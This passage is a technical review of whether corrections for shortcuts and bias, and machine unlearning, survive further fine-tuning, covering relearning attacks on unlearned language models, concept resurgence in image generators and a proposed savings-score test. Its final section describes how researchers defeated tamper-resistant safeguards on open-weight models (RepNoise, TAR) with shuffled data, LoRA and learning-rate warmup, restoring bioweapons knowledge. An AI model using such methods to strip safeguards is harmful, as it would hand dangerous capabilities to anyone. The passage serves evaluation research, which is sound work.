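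Freezing the language model lowered the bias from 12.2 to 7.8 when the model moved from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the other direction. It also failed in a test on African American English, where the model's accuracy on harmless posts fell from 81% to 65%. Jin and colleagues suspect that a frozen model has too little flexibility to learn the real task, so the new head relies on simple cues instead. Unlike the frozen DINOv2 in Fel and colleagues' experiments, this model had no projection to keep those cues from the head.

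Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, reduced gender bias in seven language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with three methods. The first projects gender out of the hidden layers, the second trains on text with the gendered words swapped, and the third trains with more dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. All three lowered the models' scores on tests of stereotyped language. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from biographies, judge whether one sentence implies another, and rate how similar two sentences are. They followed two of the models for 5,500 training steps. Gender bias rose on all three tasks, and some debiased models were more biased than the originals even early in training.

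The original models also became more biased, so part of the increase was learned from the fine-tuning data. Kaneko and colleagues point out that labels can carry a bias even if the text does not. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are both harmless, but labeling the first as implying the second teaches a stereotype. They also found that the datasets with the strongest imbalance between male and female words raised bias in the most models. But there were only three datasets, and the most imbalanced was also the largest, with 393,000 examples, while the least imbalanced had 5,700, so longer training may explain the ranking just as well.

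A likely reason for Jin and colleagues' better result is that they removed the bias while training on a related task. Their RoBERTa learned to detect hate speech without relying on group words, and most of the later tasks were similar. Kaneko and colleagues corrected general-purpose models on news text, which did not teach the models to predict an occupation without using gender. They attribute Jin and colleagues' better result to a narrow evaluation, with one language model and two datasets about gender. That explanation is less likely because Jin and colleagues, though they used only one language model, covered six datasets and three kinds of bias.

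The two studies agree better on gender. When Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on biographies and then on identifying whom a pronoun refers to, its bias was 10.5 without mitigation and 9.3 with it. A model not trained on the biographies scored 8.0, so the mitigation removed only part of the bias the biographies had added.

### Corrected image classifiers

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers corrected an image classifier with ClArC or unit pruning, trained it further on a new batch of biased images and compared it with a control model. Published evaluations test the classifier right after the correction, which may itself include fine-tuning, such as the ten epochs in *Reveal to Revise*. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) also uses ten epochs, according to Delzer and Bender, and then compares accuracy on clean and biased test images. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025)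 describes two efficient kinds of correction for medical models, one that includes fine-tuning with a modified loss and one that needs no further training.

Delzer and Bender's experiments come closest to the missing experiment. They trained ResNet-18 networks on small biased datasets, inserted a P-ClArC projection and fine-tuned the networks on the same biased images. Two of the datasets were medical. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. In Follicles, the task is to tell mature ovarian follicles from immature ones, and the shortcut is their size.

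| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average over groups, before | Average over groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, both classes biased | 9.2% | 62.6% | 55.3% | 72.1% |
| Camelyon17, one class biased | 42.1% | 65.3% | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 72.5% | 76.6% |

These networks thus relied less on the shortcut after fine-tuning on biased data than they had before the correction. But the fine-tuning lasted at most 25 epochs, and the table shows only the epoch with the best average group accuracy on the validation data, so any later return of the shortcut would not appear in it. In Fel and colleagues' simulated two-layer model, the correlation between the shortcut and the activations available to the head rose from 0.02 to 0.61 as training continued behind a fixed projection. Nobody has published a similar curve for P-ClArC on medical images.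 Delzer and Bender warn that training all the layers would undo the correction, but they did not test this.

The networks started from random weights, so the shortcut could not have come from pretraining, and no new images were added that could teach it again. The lack of new images also makes the test easier than a yearly update. On seven of the nine datasets, including Camelyon17, the uncorrected networks already classified every training image correctly, even the conflicting examples. Delzer and Bender argue that this left two other correction methods with almost no error to learn from. Next year's photographs would produce larger errors and push the network more strongly towards using the stamp.

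Mertia and colleagues projected shortcuts out of frozen CLIP activations and trained a new linear head on the biased UrbanCars images. Without any correction, the head was 38.7% accurate on the worst group. With PRISM, which uses a language model to name the likely shortcuts and then removes them, it was only 3.2% accurate. Giving PRISM the true names of both shortcuts raised accuracy to 17.7%, which was still lower than without correction.

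They suggest that the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's activations. The directions for the background and the second object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other, and the head relies on what is left. The removals may also have deleted information about the cars, since overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.9% even with the true names. Fel and colleagues' projections did keep working on a frozen backbone in Waterbirds, which has only one shortcut.

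## Relearning attacks on machine unlearning, and what carries over to shortcuts

Few researchers have tested whether a corrected classifier regains its shortcut in later training, but researchers in *machine unlearning* routinely run similar tests. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. For example, a person may have asked a company to delete their records, or a publisher may object to a model reciting its books. The data to be forgotten are the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data are the *retain set*.

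Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the aim as an approximation. If $M$ is the model trained on everything, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set, the unlearning procedure $U$ should give

$$U(M, D_f) \approx A(D_r)$$

where $A(D_r)$ is the model that the original training algorithm $A$ would produce from the retain set alone. This retrained model is the counterpart of a control model, because it never learned what the unlearned model should have lost. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so most studies check only that the unlearned model does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set.

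The simplest unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, reverses training to raise the loss on the forget set. Since this also damages other knowledge, *gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set. A third method, RMU, disturbs the activations of a few layers on text related to the forget set.

A *relearning attack* is a short fine-tuning run meant to restore what unlearning removed. The attacker may train on part of the forget set, related text, or unrelated harmless text. Xu and colleagues found that the forget set itself restores the lost knowledge fastest.

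### Recovering facts that the new data do not contain

The speed of relearning is hard to interpret on its own. As Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out, if a model relearns a fact after a certain number of steps, nobody can tell whether that is fast without a reliable baseline. Their solution was to test the model on facts that the attacker never sees. They divided a set of unrelated facts into five parts of 157 questions, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If the answers in the fifth part come back, they must have been in the weights already, because nobody could work them out from the other four. The *recovery rate* is

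$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth part, after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth part, after retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. In these tests, the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set during unlearning. Stronger RMU unlearning on the event dates cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, but accuracy on the forgotten facts was still high after retraining.

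Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts that the model had learned in a separate fine-tuning run. They taught the model random birth years for invented people and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, so those models answered at most 35% of the held-out questions correctly. A control model that had never learned the birth years answered 31.2% correctly after the same retraining, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On this one dataset, two of the three methods therefore brought the model close to the control. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on such facts overestimate how well unlearning works. A shortcut that a classifier picked up while fine-tuning on one hospital's photographs might likewise be easier to remove than one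 that came with the pretrained backbone.

In another experiment, Deeb and Roger controlled where the model stored the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. Similarly, if a classifier's head has stopped using the date stamp but its backbone still encodes it, further training could quickly restore the shortcut.

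Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also kept the answers out of the relearning data. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. For each author, they chose one book and left every question that mentioned it out of the relearning data. In one example, the original model completed a list of an author's famous books with "Le Petit Sultan", and the unlearned model completed it with "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only another of the author's books, the unlearned model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

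They repeated the test on Llama-2-7b with the Harry Potter novels, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned one answered "Hermione Granger". In both tests the attack recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. With the invented authors, the attack became less successful after more than 40 relearning steps, so a single measurement at the end of training could miss that the name had come back.

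Fine-tuning on related text can also restore whole passages. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, applied unlearning, and then fine-tuned it on general facts GPT-4 had written about the main characters. The model's completions of 15 passages became much closer to the original wording, although the facts contained no text from the excerpt.

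### Why training on one thing restores another

The effect is older than language models. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 random pairs of patterns, then disrupted what it had learned by training it on five new pairs. When they retrained it on only ten of the old pairs, the other 90 at first improved almost as fast. Each pair was stored across many weights, so retraining on some pairs pushed all the weights back towards their old values. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* reports a similar effect in people who had learned and forgotten a scrambled keyboard layout. After relearning some of the letters, they recovered others too. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, call this *free-lunch learning*, though they note that not every study finds it. They also proved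 that in linear networks it depends on how the forgetting happened. Relearning some associations helps the rest if the weights have drifted at random, but makes the rest worse if the weights have shrunk towards zero.

The proof assumes that all weights shrink by the same factor. Unit pruning is closer to shrinking than to drift because it sets weights to zero, but it does this only to some units and leaves the others intact. The proof therefore offers little reassurance about a pruned classifier, and planted triggers did return after pruning.

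Hinton and Plaut measured how much training on one association $A$ helps another association $B$ by comparing their gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, the directions in which each would change the weights:

$$\text{transfer from } A \text{ to } B = \cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

A small step on $A$ helps $B$ as much as a step on $B$ itself if the two gradients point the same way, and does nothing for $B$ if they are at right angles. This angle does not depend on how far the weights have moved, which fits Fu and Gao's finding that the size of a weight change explains little about how fast a trigger returns.

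In a simple test of this transfer, Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7b memorise lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then applied unlearning until it never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", it became more likely to continue with "Mark", which the new data never contained. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original lists, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one repetition never. By comparison, biased data repeat the pairing of stamp and melanoma hundreds or thousands of times.

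Researchers disagree about what the new text must share with the forgotten text to bring it back. In an earlier benchmark, the forgotten text returned more strongly when the new text was closer to it in topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so the closely related text also got more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result at any step, most of the related text's advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back the forgotten text about as well as text about the novels did.

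The next experiment separated topic from form, again using the invented authors. The forgotten questions asked for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while training on the second restored them within a few steps.

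Yoon and colleagues traced this to the answers, which all began with nearly the same words ("The full name of the author ... is"). Unlearning had raised the loss on those words more than on the names, so fine-tuning on sentences of the same form restored the opening, and the name followed. The gradients of the same-form questions were also closer to those of the forgotten questions. When the researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning, fine-tuning did not bring back the names once the model had been through 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of what it knew about other authors.

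Removing a date stamp could go wrong in the same way. If all the stamped photographs used for the correction come from one camera, the correction may mainly suppress what those photographs have in common, such as one typeface in one corner. Further training on photographs with a patient number printed in that corner might then undo the correction, as the same-form questions undid the unlearning. None of these studies tested this on images.

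### Neurons that hide knowledge

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for the reason that forgotten facts return so easily. They measured the influence of each neuron on the right answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A = h \cdot \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value that it works against it. Real removal should weaken the supporting neurons. In most of the models that Yang and colleagues examined, the opposing influence had instead grown by more than the supporting influence had shrunk. They call neurons that unlearning has turned against the answer *spurious unlearning neurons*, because they hide the knowledge and leave the neurons that carry it largely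 intact.

A classifier could hide a date-stamp shortcut in the same way. Suppose two units output 1 for stamped photographs and 0 for the rest, and feed the melanoma score with weights of 2 and −2. Adding a stamp to a photograph doesn't change the score, so the classifier appears not to rely on it. If further training moves the second weight to −1, half of the original reliance returns without the classifier having to learn to detect the stamp again. Fine-tuning a model to remove the shortcut can produce such a pair, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two contributions.

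Yang and colleagues tested the consequence on Llama-3.2 with questions about celebrities. The model answered 92% of them correctly before unlearning and none afterwards. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy on the remaining questions to 68% after gradient ascent, but only to 18% after negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises the model for agreeing with the forget set. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated instruction-following examples raised it to between 14% and 33%, depending on the unlearning method. Their own method, SSIUU, penalises any growth in opposing influence. With SSIUU, accuracy rose to 15% after fine-tuning on the forget set and 13% after fine-tuning on the unrelated examples, only slightly better than the best existing methods for this model. They give no figure for a control model, which might answer some questions correctly by guessing.

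### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

Xu and colleagues showed that heavier unlearning does not always help. They tested Yi-6B, a language model, with a forget set of paper abstracts and computer code. They applied gradient ascent in 100 successive rounds, each with new data to forget, at three learning rates, then fine-tuned the model on all the data it was meant to forget. The table gives accuracy.

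| Model | Forget set, after unlearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Learning rate 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. All three unlearned models looked ruined, but two recovered completely, even on the retain set, which was not in the relearning data. The third was permanently damaged. Xu and colleagues could tell them apart before relearning by the average distance between their activations and the original model's, which was about 10 and 12 for the models that recovered and 133 for the one that did not.

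The recovery on the forget set probably includes some new learning, since the researchers tested the models on the same texts they had used for relearning, and the first two models ended slightly above the original. A comparison with a model retrained without those texts would have shown how much.

Unlearning should be irreversible and should not harm performance on the retain set. Xu and colleagues found something like this only with WAGLE, a method that changes just the most influential weights. It cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. But they used retain-set data for this relearning. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance, and they report no such test for WAGLE. Unlearning with WAGLE also lowered performance on the retain set by nearly ten points.

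### Image classifiers and image generators

Image classifiers resist the ordinary relearning attack better. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, or ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100, from a ResNet-18. Fine-tuning for one epoch on a few images of a forgotten class mostly failed to bring it back. But images of that class still formed a tight cluster in the backbone's activations.

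Ha and colleagues used that cluster directly. They took five images $x_1, \dots, x_5$ of the forgotten class, ran them through the backbone $\phi$ and averaged the activations into a *prototype*:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\phi(x_i), \qquad w^{*} = \alpha\,\frac{p}{\|p\|} + (1-\alpha)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the head's current weight vector for the class, and $w^{*}$ replaces it. The attack uses more or less of the prototype depending on $\alpha$, which Ha and colleagues chose so that accuracy on the other classes fell by at most one percentage point. The attack involves no training and leaves the backbone unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes after the attack. Every network scored below 9% on these classes before the attack.

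| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the classes (control) | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DELETE | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| UNSC | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Fisher | 23.9% | 96.7% |
| Spotter | 0.2% | 3.0% |

A control trained without the CIFAR-10 class classified 58.7% of its images correctly after the attack, because a backbone trained on nine kinds of object also separates a tenth fairly well. Most of the 71.1% for UNSC is therefore what any good backbone allows, though without the control it would look like a nearly complete failure to forget. Boundary Expand is far above the control on both datasets and had clearly kept the class. Spotter, Ha and colleagues' own method, is far below it. Spotter scatters the activations of the forgotten images so that they no longer form a cluster, which makes the class harder to recover than if the network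 had never been trained on it.

The prototype resembles the artifact direction in P-ClArC, which is also built from average activations. Anyone with a few stamped and unstamped photographs could compute that direction and add it to the head's weights for melanoma, which would restore the shortcut without training. A projection kept in place before the head would block this.

Image generators can regain erased concepts even without an attacker. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from text descriptions, and then fine-tuned it on randomly chosen other concepts of the same kind. They erased 100 celebrities in one test and automobiles, ships and birds in another. The table gives the share of requested pictures in which an automatic classifier recognised the erased concept, for five of the seven erasure methods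 they compared.

| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

They call this return *concept resurgence*. Some models even drew an erased object when asked for a different one, such as an automobile when asked for an airplane. For a simplified linear version of such a generator, they proved that some resurgence is inevitable if the gradients of the new data overlap at all with the directions that erasure changed. Hinton and Plaut's cosine measures the same kind of overlap in a different setting.

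UCE changes the weights with a formula instead of by training, and little of what it removed came back. But Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *Erased or Dormant?* that concepts erased with UCE and ESD often returned after light fine-tuning on pictures of the concept itself. A removal can therefore survive training on data without the concept and still fail after training on data that contain it. Part of that return may be new learning, because one of their two attacks uses DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a generator a new subject from a handful of pictures.

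### How a shortcut differs from a set of facts

Deeb and Roger withheld a fifth of the facts from the attacker and measured recovery only on those. A shortcut is a single association, and a model can learn all of it from any photograph of a melanoma with a date stamp. No part of it can be held back for testing, so only a control model can show whether a classifier is remembering the shortcut or learning it afresh. Researchers could come closer to the unlearning test by removing one classifier's reliance on several artifacts, such as date stamps, rulers and coloured stickers. They could then fine-tune it on photographs in which only the date stamp predicts melanoma and check whether its reliance on rulers also returns.

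Further training on biased data also teaches a shortcut directly, whereas the language model began producing Hermione's name again as a side effect of training on passages without her. Training on stamped melanomas pushes a classifier to use the stamp as long as it still makes errors on them, and with enough of them even a classifier that had lost the shortcut would learn it again. Irreversible forgetting, Xu and colleagues' ideal, is therefore the wrong standard for a shortcut under biased data, because a control model would fail it too. Durable removal requires only that the corrected model learn the shortcut no faster than the control.

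Unlearning tests assume a determined attacker. Deeb and Roger ran their attack with six learning rates and kept the best result from any epoch, so their result is near the worst case. A hospital that updates its classifier does not search for the settings that best restore the date-stamp shortcut, so a single update may restore less of it. But the hospital trains on new photographs every year, and its biased data are the kind that restores a shortcut fastest. The experiments on image generators are closer to the hospital's situation because their fine-tuning data were an arbitrary sample, not chosen by an attacker.

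A control model would also learn a date stamp faster than the invented birth years. The control that had never seen the birth years stayed near chance, so almost any recovery was evidence of hidden knowledge. A date stamp is a simple pattern that a network can learn from a few images, more like the CIFAR-10 class that the control recognised after seeing five images. As with planted triggers, a corrected classifier's head start may therefore show only in the first training steps, or when very few new photographs have stamps.

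Unlearning for privacy also has a stricter goal. Deeb and Roger define full removal to mean that the weights contain no information about the answer. A corrected classifier only has to stop relying on the stamp. Finding information about the stamp in its activations or weights is therefore a reason to test whether it has a head start in relearning the shortcut, but doesn't prove that the correction failed.

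The way removal fails carries over to shortcuts better than the success rates do. Unlearning often left the knowledge in place and changed how the model used it, which low accuracy on the forget set could not reveal. Similarly, good worst-group accuracy right after a correction doesn't show that the shortcut is gone. The ranking of unlearning methods is a poor guide to projection or masking, because most of those methods change weights that later training can change back, while a projection or a mask can stay in place during further fine-tuning. The opposing neurons are relevant mainly to corrections that fine-tune the model.

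### Whether a shortcut can return without the artifact

Suppose the hospital replaces its camera, and the new photographs have no date stamp. In Fel and colleagues' two-layer model, the weights $W_s$ that carry the stamp into the activations then stop changing, because the stamp input is always zero and so their gradient is zero. If the projection removed all of $W_s$, training on unstamped photographs cannot restore the model's reliance on the stamp.

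An imperfect projection leaves a remainder, $PW_s$, and the head can come to rely on it more while learning other things. For example, suppose the remainder has length 0.1 and lies along the direction that the head uses to detect dark pigment. If the new photographs raise the head's weight along that direction from 1 to 1.5, its reliance on the stamp rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The increase is small because the remainder is small.

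In a deep network, the weights that detect stamps also help detect other features, so training on unstamped photographs can change how the network handles stamps. In the earlier example of two opposing units, a unit that responds only to stamps gets no gradient from these photographs, but one that also responds to hairs across the lesion does, and training could weaken its opposing weight by accident. Concept resurgence and the recovery of celebrity facts after ordinary instruction training show that changes of this kind can undo a removal.

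By contrast, several of the defences that Min and colleagues tested remove a planted trigger by fine-tuning on clean images, so training without the artifact can also reduce reliance on it. Salman and colleagues found that reliance on an artifact often persists through such training, but they had not removed it beforehand. For a corrected classifier, the likely result depends on the correction. Training on unstamped photographs should not bring back a shortcut removed by an accurate projection with a frozen backbone, but it might partly restore one that fine-tuning has only balanced out.

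None of these studies tested a corrected classifier on such data, although the experiment would be simple. Researchers would fine-tune the classifier only on unstamped photographs, then add stamps to the test images. The new photographs cannot teach the shortcut, so its return would suggest that the correction had only hidden it, much as the return of held-out facts did for Deeb and Roger. A stamp can also lower accuracy because it looks unfamiliar, so the researchers would need to check that it shifts predictions towards melanoma, the class it used to predict, for both benign and malignant lesions.

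## How to tell lasting removal from suppression

A corrected skin-lesion classifier can ignore date stamps for three reasons. In *suppression*, the backbone still encodes the stamp and the head can easily use it again. For example, the two stamp detectors cancel out because their head weights are 2 and −2, so a small change to either weight brings the stamp back into the prediction. In *decoupling*, the backbone still encodes the stamp, but the head gives it no weight. In *deletion*, the head receives the same activations whether or not the photograph has a stamp.

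| State | Can a probe read the stamp? | Does adding a stamp change the prediction? | What training has to do to bring the shortcut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Yes | Little or not at all | Adjust existing weights slightly |
| Decoupling | Yes | No | Give the head a weight on the stamp signal |
| Deletion | No | No | Build a new stamp signal, then use it |

All three classifiers could have the same worst-group accuracy. One classifier can also be in different states at different layers. After a P-ClArC projection, the layers below it still encode the stamp, but a linear probe on the layer above cannot detect it. Further training of the head alone therefore starts from something close to deletion, while training the whole network starts with working stamp detectors. A network can also carry the shortcut in a nonlinear form that linear probes miss, so a failed probe does not prove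 deletion.

### The relearning curve

The most direct way to test whether a removal lasts is to train the model further. A researcher copies the corrected classifier, trains the copy on biased data and measures its reliance on the stamp at intervals. A control model gets the same training. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar test for forgotten data, training a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five epochs at a fixed learning rate. After each epoch, it compares the copy's accuracy with that of a model retrained without the data.

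In the invented example below, the researcher adds stamps to clean photographs of benign moles. Reliance is how many percentage points the stamp raises the share of moles that the classifier labels melanoma.

| Training steps on biased data | Corrected classifier | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 40 | 20 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 8 |
| 400 | 38 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 38 |

The *savings score* turns the two curves into one number. The researcher picks a threshold of reliance and counts the steps each model needs to reach it:

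$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{steps the corrected model needs}}{\text{steps the control model needs}}$$

With a threshold of 20 points, the corrected classifier needs 40 steps and the control needs 400, so the score is $1 - 40/400 = 0.9$. The earlier biased training reduced the number of steps needed to learn the shortcut by 90%. A score of zero means that both classifiers learn the shortcut equally fast, and a negative score means that the corrected classifier learns it more slowly than the control.

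Psychologists have measured memory in a similar way since Hermann Ebbinghaus in the nineteenth century, by comparing how long people take to learn something with how long they take to relearn it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a closely related measure for models, the Anamnesis Index, which is near 1 when unlearning has worked and much lower when the model relearns too quickly. The savings score is essentially one minus this index. Some studies have measured relearning time in seconds, but that depends on the computer and, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) points out, reveals little about how the model learns.

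The score depends on the threshold. At 38 points, the corrected classifier needs 400 steps and the control 1,600, and the score falls to 0.75. Someone who compared only the final results, 40 points against 38, would conclude that the correction had made no difference. The threshold should therefore be one that both models reach, but not so high that both curves have flattened. If the control has not reached the threshold when training stops, the researcher can give only a lower bound on the score. If neither model reaches it, the test has found no difference, but a longer test might find one.

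A corrected model can also start closer to the threshold because the correction left some reliance behind. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated this from faster learning. The study taught the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, partly overwrote them by training on about 3,000 new ones, and then retaught the originals. Let $L(u)$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer after $u$ relearning steps. Zhou computed the gain since the start, averaged it over five early steps, and subtracted the same quantity for the control:

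$$S = \text{average of } \big[L(u) - L(0)\big]_{\text{taught}} - \text{average of } \big[L(u) - L(0)\big]_{\text{control}}, \qquad u = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16$$

After subtracting each model's starting level, the difference was about 0.18 in favour of the model that had once known the facts, and it was positive for all three random seeds. Subtraction does not fully correct for the starting level, since a model that starts higher may gain faster or slower for that reason alone. When Zhou compared the two models at matched starting levels, the difference rose to between 0.22 and 0.26.

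The same measurement works for a date stamp if $L$ is the log-odds of melanoma for a stamped benign mole. The advantage Zhou reported was largest after about two steps and had nearly vanished by the sixteenth, so measurements need to be frequent early on.

### Why "never relearns" is the wrong standard

The control in the invented table also eventually learns the shortcut and reaches 38 points, so a corrected classifier that does the same has not failed.

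*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that, by the formal definition, unlearning removes only the knowledge that a model would not have without training on the forget set. If a model retrained without those examples classifies some of them correctly, the unlearned model should too. By the same standard, correcting a shortcut has to undo the effect of the earlier biased training, but it need not prevent the model from learning the shortcut again from the next batch.

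Very slow relearning can also be a sign that the model is damaged. Zhou tried to make the model forget more thoroughly by training it on wrong answers at a high learning rate. The taught model and the control then behaved almost identically, but only because both answered at chance and could hardly predict ordinary text. Zhou discarded that run because a savings score is meaningless for a broken model. A negative score therefore has at least two explanations. The correction may have taught the classifier something that opposes the shortcut, as the harmless adapter did in Fu and Gao's experiments, or it may have damaged the classifier so badly that it learns everything slowly. Measuring accuracy on clean photographs at the same points in retraining usually shows which happened.

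### Choosing the control model

What the savings score measures depends on the control. For a planted checkerboard, a network that has never seen the trigger, like Min and colleagues' clean network, is enough, but for a date stamp the control should also share the corrected classifier's pretrained backbone.

Zhou's experiment shows how much finer the comparison can be. One of the invented facts was that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. The study gave the same base model three different histories:

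| History | What the model read | Counterpart for the date stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Stamps mostly on melanomas |
| Control | Myrorak and zoridium, but never together | Stamps equally common in both classes |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is something else | Stamps mostly on benign moles |

The taught model needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the control to reach the threshold, which is 18% of the roughly four updates that a completely new fact required. The wrong-answer model had no advantage over the control (a difference of −0.002), so the taught model's advantage came from having learned that particular pairing rather than from practice at answering the question.

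For the skin-lesion classifier, a control trained on stamps distributed evenly across diagnoses would show whether the head start comes from the pairing of stamp and melanoma or only from having learned to detect stamps. But this control has also learned that stamps carry no information, which may make it slow to adopt the shortcut. A corrected classifier that learns at an ordinary speed could then look fast by comparison. Zhou had the same problem with the model given the wrong-answer history, which its competing answer seemed to hold back slightly, and so treated the comparison as an upper bound. It is safest to also run a control that has never seen stamps. Both controls should go through the same projection or pruning as the corrected classifier.

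A control can also help to find where the head start is stored. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. For a recogniser switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers fed its decoder scrambled input (25.4%). Yet the models relearned their lost language 14% faster than models never trained on it. They also outperformed models that had started with a related language, so the advantage was partly specific to the lost language. The traces were concentrated in the first four of twelve layers, and much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without the early exposure.

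The same swap would work on a corrected classifier. If replacing its early layers with the control's removes the head start, the stamp detectors in those layers cause it, and changing only the head will not make the removal last once the whole network is trained. A control that first learned a different artifact, such as a ruler beside the lesion, would serve the same purpose as the related language.

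### Stating the training budget

A relearning curve describes one way of training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that a claim of durability can easily fail when the training changes slightly. The paper studied safeguards from two research groups, both meant to survive fine-tuning of language models whose weights anyone can download. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), removes knowledge about bioweapons and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

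Qi and colleagues repeated the original test of RepNoise with the training data shuffled and everything else unchanged. In five runs at each of two learning rates, the most harmful result was almost as bad as for the model without the safeguard. TAR had reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about bioweapons to about 25%, which is chance. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to only about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the highest accuracy exceeded 60% for all three, close to the original model's. The published numbers fell within the range of these runs, so they were real results that happened to be favourable.

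Other small changes mattered as much. A standard training program broke both safeguards more reliably than the developers' own code. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter also largely defeated TAR, a result its developers had reported but not emphasised.

The most instructive change was to the learning rate. TAR makes the gradients extremely large at the start of fine-tuning, so the first steps wreck the model and the attack seems to fail. When Qi and colleagues increased the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and then let it decay, the attack succeeded consistently. A corrected classifier could likewise pass a relearning test just because the learning rate was so high that training became unstable.

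A good durability claim is like the rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives. A similar claim for the skin-lesion classifier would be: "We trained the corrected classifier and the control five times each, for 400 steps on 1,000 new photographs in which 95% of the melanomas were stamped. We trained only the head, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The corrected classifier relied on the stamp no more than the control did." Changing any of these details can change the result, especially which layers are free to train.

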